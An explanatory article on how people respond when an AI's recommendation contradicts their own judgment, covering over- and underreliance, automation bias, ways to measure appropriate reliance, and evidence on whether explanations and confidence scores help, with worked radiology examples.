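# Explanations and confidence displays when an AI's recommendation contradicts the person deciding

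## What happens when an AI contradicts the person deciding

In hospitals, banks and courts, AI systems often recommend an answer, which a person with the authority to decide then accepts or rejects. Law and professional custom keep this arrangement in place even where the software is more accurate than the person. The European AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes uses, and a court can hold a doctor responsible but not an algorithm. How well the arrangement works depends largely on the cases in which the person and the software give different answers, and on what the screen shows when they do.

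Imagine a radiologist who sees a faint shadow at the base of one lung on a chest X-ray, attributes it to the patient's posture, and is ready to report no pneumonia. A panel beside the image shows "pneumonia, 82%". Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied a similar setting in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, some of which came with disease probabilities from an algorithm trained on about 250,000 labelled images.

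"Pneumonia" is the *recommendation*, the answer the AI proposes and the radiologist may accept or reject. The 82% is the *confidence score*, the AI's stated probability that its recommendation is right. An *explanation* is anything the screen shows as the reason for the recommendation. For an X-ray, it is often a coloured overlay on the regions that most affected the output. A loan officer might see a bar chart of how much income, debt and payment history each affected an applicant's score. Some systems show similar past cases, and a language model can write a rationale.

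It also matters when the radiologist sees the recommendation. In a *one-step workflow*, it is on the screen from the start, and she gives a single answer. In a *two-step workflow*, she records her own answer, sees the recommendation, and then gives a final answer. Only the two-step workflow records what she thought before the software could influence her.

### Why disagreement is the case to watch

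Suppose a doctor has already settled on pneumonia when the AI's panel recommends the same diagnosis. She accepts, and the log records an acceptance, as it would if she had never looked at the panel. Her reliance on the AI shows in *disagreement cases*, where her own answer differs from the recommendation and she must either keep it or give it up for the AI's (*switching*). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that reliance cannot be inferred when the two answers coincide, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measure of appropriate reliance to initial disagreements for the same reason. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* and found disagreement in about a third of cases, so an agreement rate computed over all cases comes mostly from cases that give no information about reliance.

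The radiologist's disagreement can end in four ways:

| | She switches to "pneumonia" | She keeps "no pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has pneumonia (AI right) | Right recommendation accepted | Underreliance |
| The patient does not (AI wrong) | Overreliance | Wrong recommendation rejected |

*Overreliance* is accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting one that is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these behaviors from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a radiologist who is short of time may follow software she does not much trust. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, but when there are three or more possible answers, both can be wrong, and switching to the AI's answer then replaces one error with another.

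*Appropriate reliance* means accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition that requires the person to distinguish between the two. A radiologist who avoids underreliance by accepting every recommendation, or overreliance by ignoring them all, does not meet that definition.

People pair a decision maker with an AI partly in the hope of *complementary performance*, where the two together are more accurate than either alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets the benchmark at the best possible combination of the information in the person's own prediction and in the AI's. The pair can outperform both only if each has information the other lacks. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists' diagnoses improved when they could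 read the patient's clinical history, which the algorithm never received, so they did have information the AI lacked. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, but showing radiologists these predictions did not improve diagnoses on average.

### Reactions to a bare recommendation

The best evidence on how people respond to AI advice without an explanation is Berger and colleagues' pooled data, which cover more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, hotel reviews and predicting rearrest. The AI gave an answer alone, an answer with an indication of confidence, or a probability.

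When the AI contradicted people and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they switched away from their own correct answer 20% of the time. So people distinguish good contradicting advice from bad, but only weakly.

Out of 1,000 cases, the AI correctly contradicted the person in about 210, and people passed up the better answer in roughly 139 of those. It wrongly contradicted the person in about 130, and people gave up a correct answer in roughly 26 of those. Because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong, underreliance was about five times as common as overreliance on these averages.

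A second comparison in the same data suggests why. In a simulated procedure, another person who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie. When the AI was right, the tie-breaker sided with it 71% of the time, twice as often as people who had seen its advice switched to its answer. So the evidence in these cases usually favoured the AI's answer, but people who already held a different one were slow to see that. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time.

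In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who saw only an overall recommendation followed 67.8% of right recommendations and overrode 43.8% of wrong ones across all trials, so they went along with more than half of the AI's errors. These rates include trials in which the person might have made the same mistake unaided, so they don't show how often participants abandoned a correct answer because of the AI.

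### Overweighting one's own opinion

Psychologists documented the reluctance to switch long before AI advisers became common. In the standard experiment, a person estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, sees an adviser's estimate, and may then revise their own. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved an average of 39% of the way towards the advice. At that average, someone who first guessed 100 kilometres and then saw an estimate of 200 would revise to 139.

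The usual benchmark is moving 50% of the way toward the advice, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates tends to cancel some of the error in each. Researchers call moving less than this *egocentric discounting*. The benchmark is too low when the adviser is an AI that is clearly better than the person. People moved 32%, 37% and 48% of the way when the description of the adviser suggested low, neutral and high quality. These descriptions mattered more than anything else the analysis tested, and the researchers could not establish a separate effect of the advice's actual accuracy. The 39% figure is, if anything, too high, since there were signs of publication bias and the usual scoring counts a move away from the advice as zero.

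The discounting has several possible explanations, which can all be true at once. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two. People anchor on their first estimate and adjust too little, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. If not knowing the adviser's reasons is a large part of the problem, showing the AI's reasons should help, which is much of the case for explanations. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes the effect to confidence in one's first decision combined with little trust in the advice.

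Not knowing who is more accurate does not seem to fully explain why people favour their own judgment over advice. In the experiments of *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, people still did this after the researchers had told them how accurate they and the adviser were. They missed an average of 13% of the possible gain in accuracy.

The same habit appears with AI advice. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) shifted their beliefs towards the AI's recommendations but still gave weight to their own first assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also underweighted the AI, which they call automation neglect. The radiologists also mistakenly treated their own reading and the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray and the same misleading shadow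 could fool both. In the researchers' model, underweighting alone only reduces the AI's benefit, but ignoring the overlap can make decisions worse than they would have been without AI. The radiologists' diagnoses did get worse with AI in the cases where it was uncertain.

### Deferring to the machine

The opposite finding has an equally long history. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People may act on wrong advice or overlook problems that the system failed to flag. Research on aviation and equipment monitoring established both errors with older, non-AI systems, and the report also finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis.

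The strictest way to measure automation bias is to count the cases in which people abandon a correct first judgment to follow wrong advice, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes in a study of pathologists. Automation bias can also lead people to overlook a problem that the AI missed. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a study in which radiologists read 60 mammograms. In the cases where the AI had missed a cancer, radiologists working without it had a sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) 32% higher than those working with it. The study was designed so that the AI erred on 28 of the 60 images, so the result measures how much an AI error harms a radiologist's reading when it happens, but gives little information about how often that would be in a clinic.

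Both findings can be true because they concern different errors, and the same person can make both. Someone who switches to the AI's answer in about a third of disagreements, with only a weak sense of when the AI is right, will reject a lot of good advice (underreliance) and accept some bad advice (overreliance). Berger and colleagues model this using people's general willingness to take advice and their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Greater willingness reduces underreliance but increases overreliance. Only a better ability to tell right advice from wrong reduces both, and a display that just makes the AI more persuasive doesn't improve that ability.

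Whether people discount an AI's advice or defer to it also depends on the circumstances. Experiments on discounting nearly always make people commit to an estimate first, which gives them an opinion to defend. A radiologist who opens an image with the AI's marks already on it may never form an independent opinion, and this probably explains some of the difference. According to *Bias in the Loop* (2025), task difficulty and people's knowledge of AI affect whether they defer to algorithms or avoid them, and people who have seen an algorithm err turn against it even when it outperforms humans overall. Earlier work reviewed in *Stuck on Suggestions* found that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a system contradicted it.

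### Confirmed and contradicted, side by side

Few experiments have directly compared advice that confirms a person's choice with advice that contradicts it. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) did, in 648 trials with 81 laypeople. For each of eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A synthetic voice then recommended a diagnosis, with a reason two or three sentences long, and participants answered again. The researchers had scripted the advice to confirm the participant's choice in half the trials and contradict it in the other half.

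| | AI confirmed | AI contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Participant changed the diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Estimated time to final decision | 2.6 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

The contrast in the first row is partly trivial, since people have little reason to drop an answer the AI has just repeated. The 45.7% switching rate is more informative. It is well above the rates in the pooled data, perhaps because these were laypeople with little to go on, and perhaps because the advice came with a reason. People took 1.82 times as long when the AI contradicted them as when it confirmed their answer, but the difference was only about two seconds. A human-like voice and a machine-like voice produced no detectable difference on any measure.

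The researchers interpret the confidence result as *confirmation bias*, the tendency to give more weight to evidence for what one already believes. (Clinicians also rate advice more highly when it matches their own diagnosis.) The researchers argue that an even-handed person would lose about as much confidence from a contradiction as she gains from a confirmation. But even a perfect reasoner could report smaller losses than gains, because the second rating concerns the final answer, and a person whom the AI contradicts can switch to its answer if that now looks more likely.

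Confidence fell by 0.36 points in trials where participants kept their diagnosis. When they switched, they were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. A loss of 0.36 compared with a gain of 0.96 looks like confirmation bias, although the participants who kept their diagnosis were presumably those who found the advice least convincing. No answer counted as correct in this study, so the 45.7% cannot be divided into good and bad switches.

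The size of the initial disagreement may matter too. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (September 2026), Rahman, Cowan and Desai asked 240 people with investing experience to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss the ranking with a chatbot, and then rank the stocks again. The researchers had assigned the chatbot a ranking to defend regardless of the participant's view, and the facts shown could support any order. By chance, 35 people began in full agreement with the chatbot and 113 began as far from it as three stocks allow.

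People who began furthest from the chatbot's ranking moved most towards it (a correlation of 0.40). Much of this is arithmetic, because people with a wider gap have more room to move. When the researchers recalculated movement as a share of the initial gap, the share neither rose nor fell with distance. The lack of a fall is more surprising, because people often discount advice more heavily the further it is from their own view. The chatbot argued its case over at least five exchanges, which puts much more pressure on people than showing them a number in a panel.

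The further people began from the chatbot's ranking, the less right they judged it (a correlation of −0.23) and the less confidence they gained from the conversation. Their ratings of the chatbot's trustworthiness and intelligence had no detectable relation to this distance. A designer who asked participants only for their opinion of the advice would have guessed that it moved the people who began furthest away the least.

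## How to measure whether a display helps

A display helps if it brings people closer to appropriate reliance on the AI. Counting right answers cannot show this, because the count can also rise when a display merely persuades people to follow the AI more often. A useful measure has to distinguish better judgment from greater willingness to follow the AI.

### Two ratios for the two-step workflow

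In a two-step workflow, two numbers describe how people handle disagreement. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, defined both:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches, out of all those in which she was wrong and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which she holds firm, out of all those in which she was right and the AI was wrong.

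Someone who always recognised the better answer would score 100% on both measures. Neither score is very informative on its own, since a person who never changes her mind also scores 100% on self-reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues applied the ratios to 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that most influenced it.

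| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right (relative AI reliance) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Held firm when the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance) | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Switched when the AI was wrong | 28.1% | 30.5% |

The group kept their own decision in 71.9% of the cases where the AI was wrong and in about 70% of the cases where it was right, so they rejected good and bad advice at almost the same rate. The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar rates don't support that.

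With highlighting, the gap between the two switching rates grew from 1.5 points to about 8. The researchers concluded that highlighting reduced underreliance without increasing overreliance, because the change in relative AI reliance was barely statistically significant and the change in relative self-reliance was not significant. These separate tests don't directly test whether the gap grew. Each of the four rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 7-point change in the gap could be chance.

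Ibrahim and colleagues describe how some researchers combine the two ratios into a single figure, by adding them or dividing one by the other. The sum equals 1 plus the gap between the switching rates, so it stays the same when a display raises both rates by the same amount. It also doesn't show whether the remaining errors are mostly overreliance or underreliance, which matters if one kind does more harm.

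### What one-step studies must measure instead

Suppose a radiologist and an AI read the same 100 X-rays for pneumonia. The AI is right on 75 and the radiologist, working alone, is right on 65. They agree on 70 X-rays, and are both right on 55 of those and both wrong on 15. They disagree on the other 30, where the AI is right on 20 and the radiologist on 10.

In a one-step workflow, researchers can't tell which of her answers the recommendation changed. They can only count how often she accepts right recommendations and how often wrong ones. Even if she ignored the panel, her answers would match 55 of the AI's 75 right recommendations (73%) and 15 of its 25 wrong ones (60%).

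A one-step study therefore needs another group that reads the same X-rays without AI. If 60% of unaided answers match the AI's errors and 70% of aided answers do, the AI has raised agreement with its errors by 10 percentage points. This average cannot show which decisions the AI changed, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. As a partial remedy, Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on unaided decisions to estimate what each person would have answered without AI.

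Researchers accept these limits partly because many workplaces never ask for an independent answer, and partly because asking for one may change how people respond to the advice.

Papers often count different things as "overreliance." *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* finds three conventions across 22 experiments. Ten use Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. Another ten follow an older convention that counts every final answer matching a wrong recommendation as overreliance, including the 15 X-rays that the radiologist would have misread anyway. The other two classify every combination of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental. Readers comparing overreliance rates across papers first have to check which cases each rate counts.

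### More right answers without better judgment

Now let the radiologist record her own answer first, and try three versions of the screen on the same 100 X-rays.

| Screen | Switches when the AI is right (20 cases) | Switches when the AI is wrong (10 cases) | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 72 |
| B | 70% | 50% | 74 |
| C | 60% | 10% | 76 |

Each total includes the 55 X-rays that she and the AI both got right. With screen A, she gets 10 more right by switching to the AI's correct answer and 7 more by keeping her own, for a total of 72.

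She gets two more answers right with screen B than with screen A, but she is no better at telling good advice from bad. Her switching rate is 20 percentage points higher in both columns. She gains only because the AI is right in most of the disagreements.

The general rule is short. Let *n* be the number of disagreement cases and *p* the share of them in which the AI is right. If a display raises the switching rate by *d* in all of them, the person gains *npd* right answers where the AI is right and loses *n*(1 − *p*)*d* where it is wrong. The net change is

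*npd* − *n*(1 − *p*)*d* = *nd*(2*p* − 1).

For screens A and B this is 30 × 0.2 × (2 × ⅔ − 1) = 2. The result is positive whenever *p* is above one half, no matter how poorly the person judges the advice.

If each side is right in 15 of the 30 disagreements, 2*p* − 1 is zero. Moving from A to B then gains three right answers and loses three. Moving from A to C still gains 4.5 on average, because C improves the choice of when to switch. If the AI is right in fewer than half of the disagreements, a display that makes people follow the AI more often reduces accuracy.

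Screen C is also the only one with which the person does better than the AI alone, which gets 75 right. According to Schemmer and colleagues, this happens only if the wrong recommendations she correctly rejects outnumber the right ones she rejects. With screen C she rejects nine wrong recommendations and eight right ones. With screen B she rejects five wrong ones and six right ones.

In the formula, *p* is the AI's accuracy in disagreements, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. In the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, the AI was right in 77% of all cases but in only about 62% of disagreements. If people in those studies had switched to the AI's answer 10 percentage points more often, whether the AI was right or wrong, they would have gained about 21 right answers per 1,000 cases and lost about 13, a net gain of 8. A designer who used 77% would wrongly predict a net gain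 of 18.

Measuring accuracy only on cases where the person and the AI disagree doesn't solve the problem either, although five of the 22 experiments in the review report that figure. In the example, accuracy on these cases rises from 57% with screen A to 63% with screen B.

The formula assumes two possible answers. With three or more, the net change is *d* times the difference between the number of disagreements in which the AI is right and the number in which the person is right.

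### Separating ability from willingness

Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, puts a number on the difference between screens B and C. It treats switching to right advice as a hit and switching to wrong advice as a false alarm. The function *Z* converts each rate into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 30% becomes −0.52. Two measures follow:

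- *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is *Z*(hit rate) − *Z*(false alarm rate). It describes how well the person tells right advice from wrong.
- The *criterion*, written *c*, is −½ × [*Z*(hit rate) + *Z*(false alarm rate)]. It describes how much persuading she needs, and lower values mean that she switches more readily.

Screens A and B both give a sensitivity of 0.52, but the criterion is 0.26 for A and −0.26 for B. Screen C gives a sensitivity of 1.53.

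The same calculation lets us compare real results on a common scale. The average switching rates in the pooled data, 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong advice, correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.43. In the hotel-review experiment, sensitivity was 0.04 for people who saw only the verdict and 0.23 for people who also saw the highlighting. These figures are rough because they come from group averages and people differ. In the model that Berger and colleagues fitted to their data, people fell short in both ability and willingness.

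### Recovering reliance from three published numbers

Many papers on one-step workflows report only how often people agreed with the AI and how accurate their final decisions were. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that, when there are two possible answers, readers can calculate how often people accepted or overrode right and wrong recommendations. The calculation uses the AI's accuracy (*P*), the share of recommendations that people accept (*A*) and the accuracy of the final decisions (*F*). The share of all cases in which people accepted a right recommendation is (*P* + *A* + *F* − 1) ÷ 2, and the shares for wrong acceptances, right overrides and wrong overrides follow by subtraction.

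The researchers applied this to an earlier experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan, in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. People who saw static explanations accepted 85.9% of its recommendations and were right in 61.5% of cases. It follows that they accepted about 85% of the right recommendations and 87% of the wrong ones. Most of their few overrides were mistakes. Neither the agreement rate nor the accuracy figure alone would have shown this.

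The framework also gives the range of results that is possible at each level of acceptance. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people accept 70% of its recommendations, final accuracy can lie anywhere between 40% and 100%. It reaches 100% if they accept exactly the right ones, and it falls to 40% if every recommendation they override was right. People who cannot tell the difference at all would average 58%, according to the formula

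expected accuracy = (1 − *P*) + (2*P* − 1) × *A*.

This is the earlier rule applied to all cases instead of only to disagreements. With a 70% accurate AI, each 10-point increase in acceptance raises accuracy by 4 points, even if people accept recommendations at random.

Two displays can raise accuracy equally for opposite reasons. In Schoeffer and colleagues' example, the AI is right 70% of the time, and people start by accepting half of its recommendations at random, which makes them 50% accurate. One display makes them accept only 30% of recommendations, all of them right, and their accuracy rises to 60%. Another makes them accept 90%, including every wrong one, and their accuracy also rises to 60%. If a study measured only accuracy, the two displays would appear equally good.

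People who override an AI too often cannot improve on its accuracy, however well they choose which recommendations to override. To beat an AI with accuracy *P*, they must accept more than 2*P* − 1 of its recommendations, which is 40% for an AI with 70% accuracy and 80% for one with 90%. In the second case, only 10% of recommendations are wrong, so if a doctor overrides more than 20%, most of her overrides must be mistakes.

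The framework includes a score for the quality of reliance, which runs from 0 at the bottom of the possible range to 1 at the top. In an earlier version of the work, *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues pointed out that when an AI is 70% accurate, people who cannot tell right advice from wrong score 0.7 if they accept 30% of its recommendations and 0.3 if they accept 70%, though their judgment is equally poor in both cases. A display that only changes how often people accept recommendations can therefore appear to change the quality of their reliance, so it is safer to compare the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations directly.

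### Too few switches, or switches in the wrong cases

A designer who knows that a display falls short also needs to know what to fix. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, divides the shortfall into two parts by comparing real people with an ideal decision maker who sees the same information. The calculation has four steps, here with the 100 X-rays:

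1. The *baseline* is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person. Here it is 75.
2. The *benchmark* is the best result from choosing between the two answers case by case. Here it is at most 85, because both answers are wrong on 15 X-rays.
3. A second ideal decision maker must switch exactly as often as the real person did, but may choose the best cases for it. The distance between this result and the benchmark is the *reliance loss*, the cost of switching too often or too rarely.
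4. The remaining distance down to the person's actual result is the *discrimination loss*, the cost of switching in the wrong cases.

| Screen | Switches out of 30 | Right answers | Best result with that many switches | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 72 | 78 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 19 | 74 | 84 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 13 | 76 | 78 | 7 | 2 |

With screen B the radiologist switches about as often as she should, but in the wrong cases. Persuading her further would achieve little. With screen C she chooses her switches well and makes too few of them, so it might help to tell her how accurate the AI has been. (The framework expresses each loss as a fraction of the distance between baseline and benchmark, which is 10 here.)

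Her sensitivity is the same with A and B, but discrimination loss is higher for B. This is because the loss measures how many right answers she loses through poor discrimination at a given amount of switching, not her skill. Guo and colleagues also caution that a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

The benchmark of 85 is optimistic because it assumes that each X-ray contains enough evidence to show which answer is right. Real evidence is often ambiguous, so the researchers also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases and finding the best policy for each group. The two ratios don't account for this ambiguity. Suppose a doctor follows a recommendation that has a 90% chance of being right given everything she can see, and it turns out to be wrong. The ratios count this as overreliance, even though her choice was sound by the decision-theoretic measure,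 which is based on how often a person should switch given the available information.

It can also account for unequal stakes. A missed pneumonia may do far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up scan, and the calculation works equally well with harms and benefits in place of right answers. But it treats every decision as a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it does not suit numerical estimates, where people usually settle between the two.

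Applying the method to older experiments changes some of their conclusions. In a well-known study by Bansal and colleagues, participants followed the AI slightly too often, but nearly all of their lost performance came from following it in the wrong cases. An experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews turned out to be a poor test of complementary performance, because the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers.

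Before building a display, a designer can check whether one could help by having people and the AI answer the same cases separately and counting how often the person is right where the AI is wrong. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, trace such cases to differences in ability as well as in information. If such cases are rare, no explanation or confidence score can make the pair much more accurate than the AI alone.

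### Why trust ratings cannot replace behaviour

Questionnaires are cheaper than any of these methods. A typical one asks people to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. This measures one attitude per person, usually formed over a whole session, whereas appropriate reliance depends on what the person does in each case. A radiologist who gives the software a 6 may be following it in just those disagreements where it is wrong.

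In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, although people who saw the highlighting switched to right advice 9 points more often. People with more trust switched more often to both right and wrong advice. If that pattern is causal, a display that raises trust would increase both kinds of switching, as screen B does.

Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because other factors, such as perceived risk and self-confidence, also affect what people do. Ratings can still be useful for other purposes, such as finding out whether staff understand the display or find it tiring. Twenty of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* collected ratings as well as behavioural measures.

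Measures of behaviour can also mislead if researchers do not separate right advice from wrong. Eight of the experiments report how often people agreed with the AI, and eight report how often they switched. A rise in either rate alone could reflect better reliance, worse reliance or no change in judgment.

### Choosing the comparison groups

A study of a new display needs at least three conditions, with people assigned to them at random and the same cases in each:

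- People who work without AI show what people can do alone. In a two-step study their first answers can serve this purpose.
- People in the *recommendation-only condition* see the AI's answer with no explanation or confidence score.
- People in the third condition see the full display.

Testing a display requires comparing it with a condition in which people see only the AI's recommendation. If people with AI and explanations do better than people without AI, the recommendation alone may be responsible. The comparison should also include the AI's own accuracy on the same cases, which is easy to calculate.

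Adding a condition with a meaningless explanation can show whether an explanation's content matters. Lai and Tan gave some participants a heatmap with random highlighting. According to the summary by Guo and colleagues, these people were more accurate than people who saw only the AI's verdict, and accepted more of its recommendations. The random highlighting contained no information about the review, but the AI was much better than the participants, so anything that made them follow it more often would have improved their results. Without the random heatmap, researchers could easily have credited a real heatmap's whole benefit to what it highlighted.

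Including a comparison group without AI can reveal effects that don't show up in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in five groups whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group had no AI, one saw a bare recommendation, one saw a recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues, one could explore alternatives to the recommendation, and one could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

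The researchers then applied signal detection theory to the task itself, counting a correctly detected theme as a hit. All three groups that saw a recommendation needed less evidence than people without AI to say that the theme was present. The group that explored evidence without a recommendation did not differ detectably from people without AI. In cancer screening, a shift like this would mean more false alarms and fewer missed tumours, though overall accuracy could stay the same. Greater knowledge of the task made people better at telling puzzles with the theme from those without it, but had no detectable effect on how much evidence they needed, though all the participants were members of the public.

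### Incentives and error cases

Participants also need a reason to think about each decision. In an online study, someone who accepts every recommendation finishes sooner and usually earns the same. Schemmer and colleagues paid a base of €5.83 plus 12 cents for each right answer, so a perfect score added €1.92. The bonus also determines which decision is best for the participant. If missing a disease is worse than a false alarm in the real job, the bonus should reflect that, or participants will be solving a different problem from the one the display is meant to help with.

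The hardest requirement to meet is having enough cases in which the AI is wrong. A good AI makes few errors, and relative self-reliance is calculated only from those where the person was initially right. The X-ray example has 10 such cases in 100, so a participant who reads 20 X-rays sees about two.

Suppose a new display reduces switching to wrong advice from 30% to 20%. A study needs about 290 cases per group in which wrong advice contradicts the person to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. If each person sees two such cases, that means 145 people per group, and somewhat more in practice because the same person's decisions tend to be similar.

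Researchers can reduce the numbers needed by including extra AI errors. The hotel-review AI was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose 16 reviews so that it was wrong on eight. This also meant that a uniform rise in switching would have lowered accuracy slightly, because participants' first answers were right about 54% of the time and the AI was right on 50% of the chosen reviews. Yet accuracy rose 2.5 points between first and final answers for people who saw highlighting and fell 1.6 points for the others, a statistically significant difference. This is better evidence of improved discrimination than the two ratios gave, but it is still not strong, because the highlighting group started from a lower level and the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

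Accuracy in a test with extra AI errors does not predict accuracy at work. The designer can estimate accuracy at work by applying the two switching rates from the test to the mix of disagreements expected in practice, as in the X-ray example. The estimate is approximate because people tend to follow an AI less when it performs worse, so those who notice the extra errors may be more sceptical than they would be at work.

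Results for individual participants are especially sensitive to chance. Benk and Miller gave each person ten test puzzles and an AI with 70% accuracy, so each person encountered about three AI errors. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that when seven of ten recommendations are right, someone who accepts seven at random has an 18% chance of doing better than the AI.

Pooling participants helps, but a large sample can still contain few relevant errors. The experiments in the review had 309 participants on average. If that many people were split into three groups and each person saw two relevant AI errors, each group would have about 206 cases, too few to detect the ten-point improvement reliably.

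## Why explanations raise agreement with right and wrong advice alike

Explanations made people accept more right recommendations and more wrong ones in most of the experiments that tested for this. Explanations are meant to help people reject wrong recommendations by exposing the poor reasons behind them. The radiologist can keep her own answer if the overlay shows that the AI based "pneumonia" on a shadow she knows to be harmless, and switch if it marks something she overlooked. This only works if people can tell from the reasons which recommendations are wrong.

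### An AI no better than the people it advises

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight of them and found that the AI had been more accurate than the people in every one. In one, on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. With an AI that much better, people could improve their accuracy just by following it more often, and using the AI's answers alone would have been more accurate still.

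Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. If people switched to the AI's answer more often regardless of whether it was right, they would gain about as many right answers as they lost. The study recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

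The workers saw the recommendation from the start and learned after each answer whether they had been right. On the reviews, they earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI, which scored 84%. The baseline group saw the recommendation with a confidence score, and other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. For LSAT questions, it was a short argument written by one of the researchers. Each condition had about 100 people.

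People shown the AI's recommendation and confidence score judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for unaided people. With highlighting added, they judged 88% correctly. Explanations did not make people significantly more accurate than the confidence score did in any of the three tasks.

The researchers then separated the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong:

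| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People's accuracy in pilot studies | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Effect of explaining the AI's answer on accuracy where the AI was wrong | Lower | 5% higher | Lower |
| Participants who said they mostly ignored the AI | 23% | 30% | 11% |

On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations raised people's accuracy where the AI was right and lowered it where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy can easily hide this. The AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 beer reviews, so a 1-point rise in accuracy on the other 42 would offset a 5-point fall on those eight.

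The pattern was reversed for book reviews. The researchers suggest that participants may have learned to discount the AI because they caught it making obvious mistakes, as most of its errors were on reviews that people found easy. One worker reported giving up on the AI's advice after it led to two wrong answers. However, the researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and the tasks also differ in other ways.

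Bansal and colleagues also tried to make the display less one-sided when the AI was unsure. Their *adaptive explanations* highlighted evidence for both answers when the confidence score fell below about 89%, as it did for half the reviews, and only evidence for the recommended answer otherwise. Seven of the AI's eight errors were in the low-confidence half, so most of them were shown with counter-evidence. People agreed with the AI less often on the low-confidence reviews, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was still right on 18 of those 25 reviews, so people who were generally more reluctant to accept its answers rejected some right ones as well as some wrong ones.

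People were also no more accurate when a researcher picked out the most convincing phrases by hand than when the software chose them. On the beer reviews, however, 70% of people who saw adaptive explanations with hand-picked phrases rated the AI's assistance as useful, against 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

Everyone in the experiment who saw a recommendation also saw a confidence score. Adding explanations made no measurable difference, but the experiment did not test what explanations add to a recommendation shown without a score.

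### Explanations and switching

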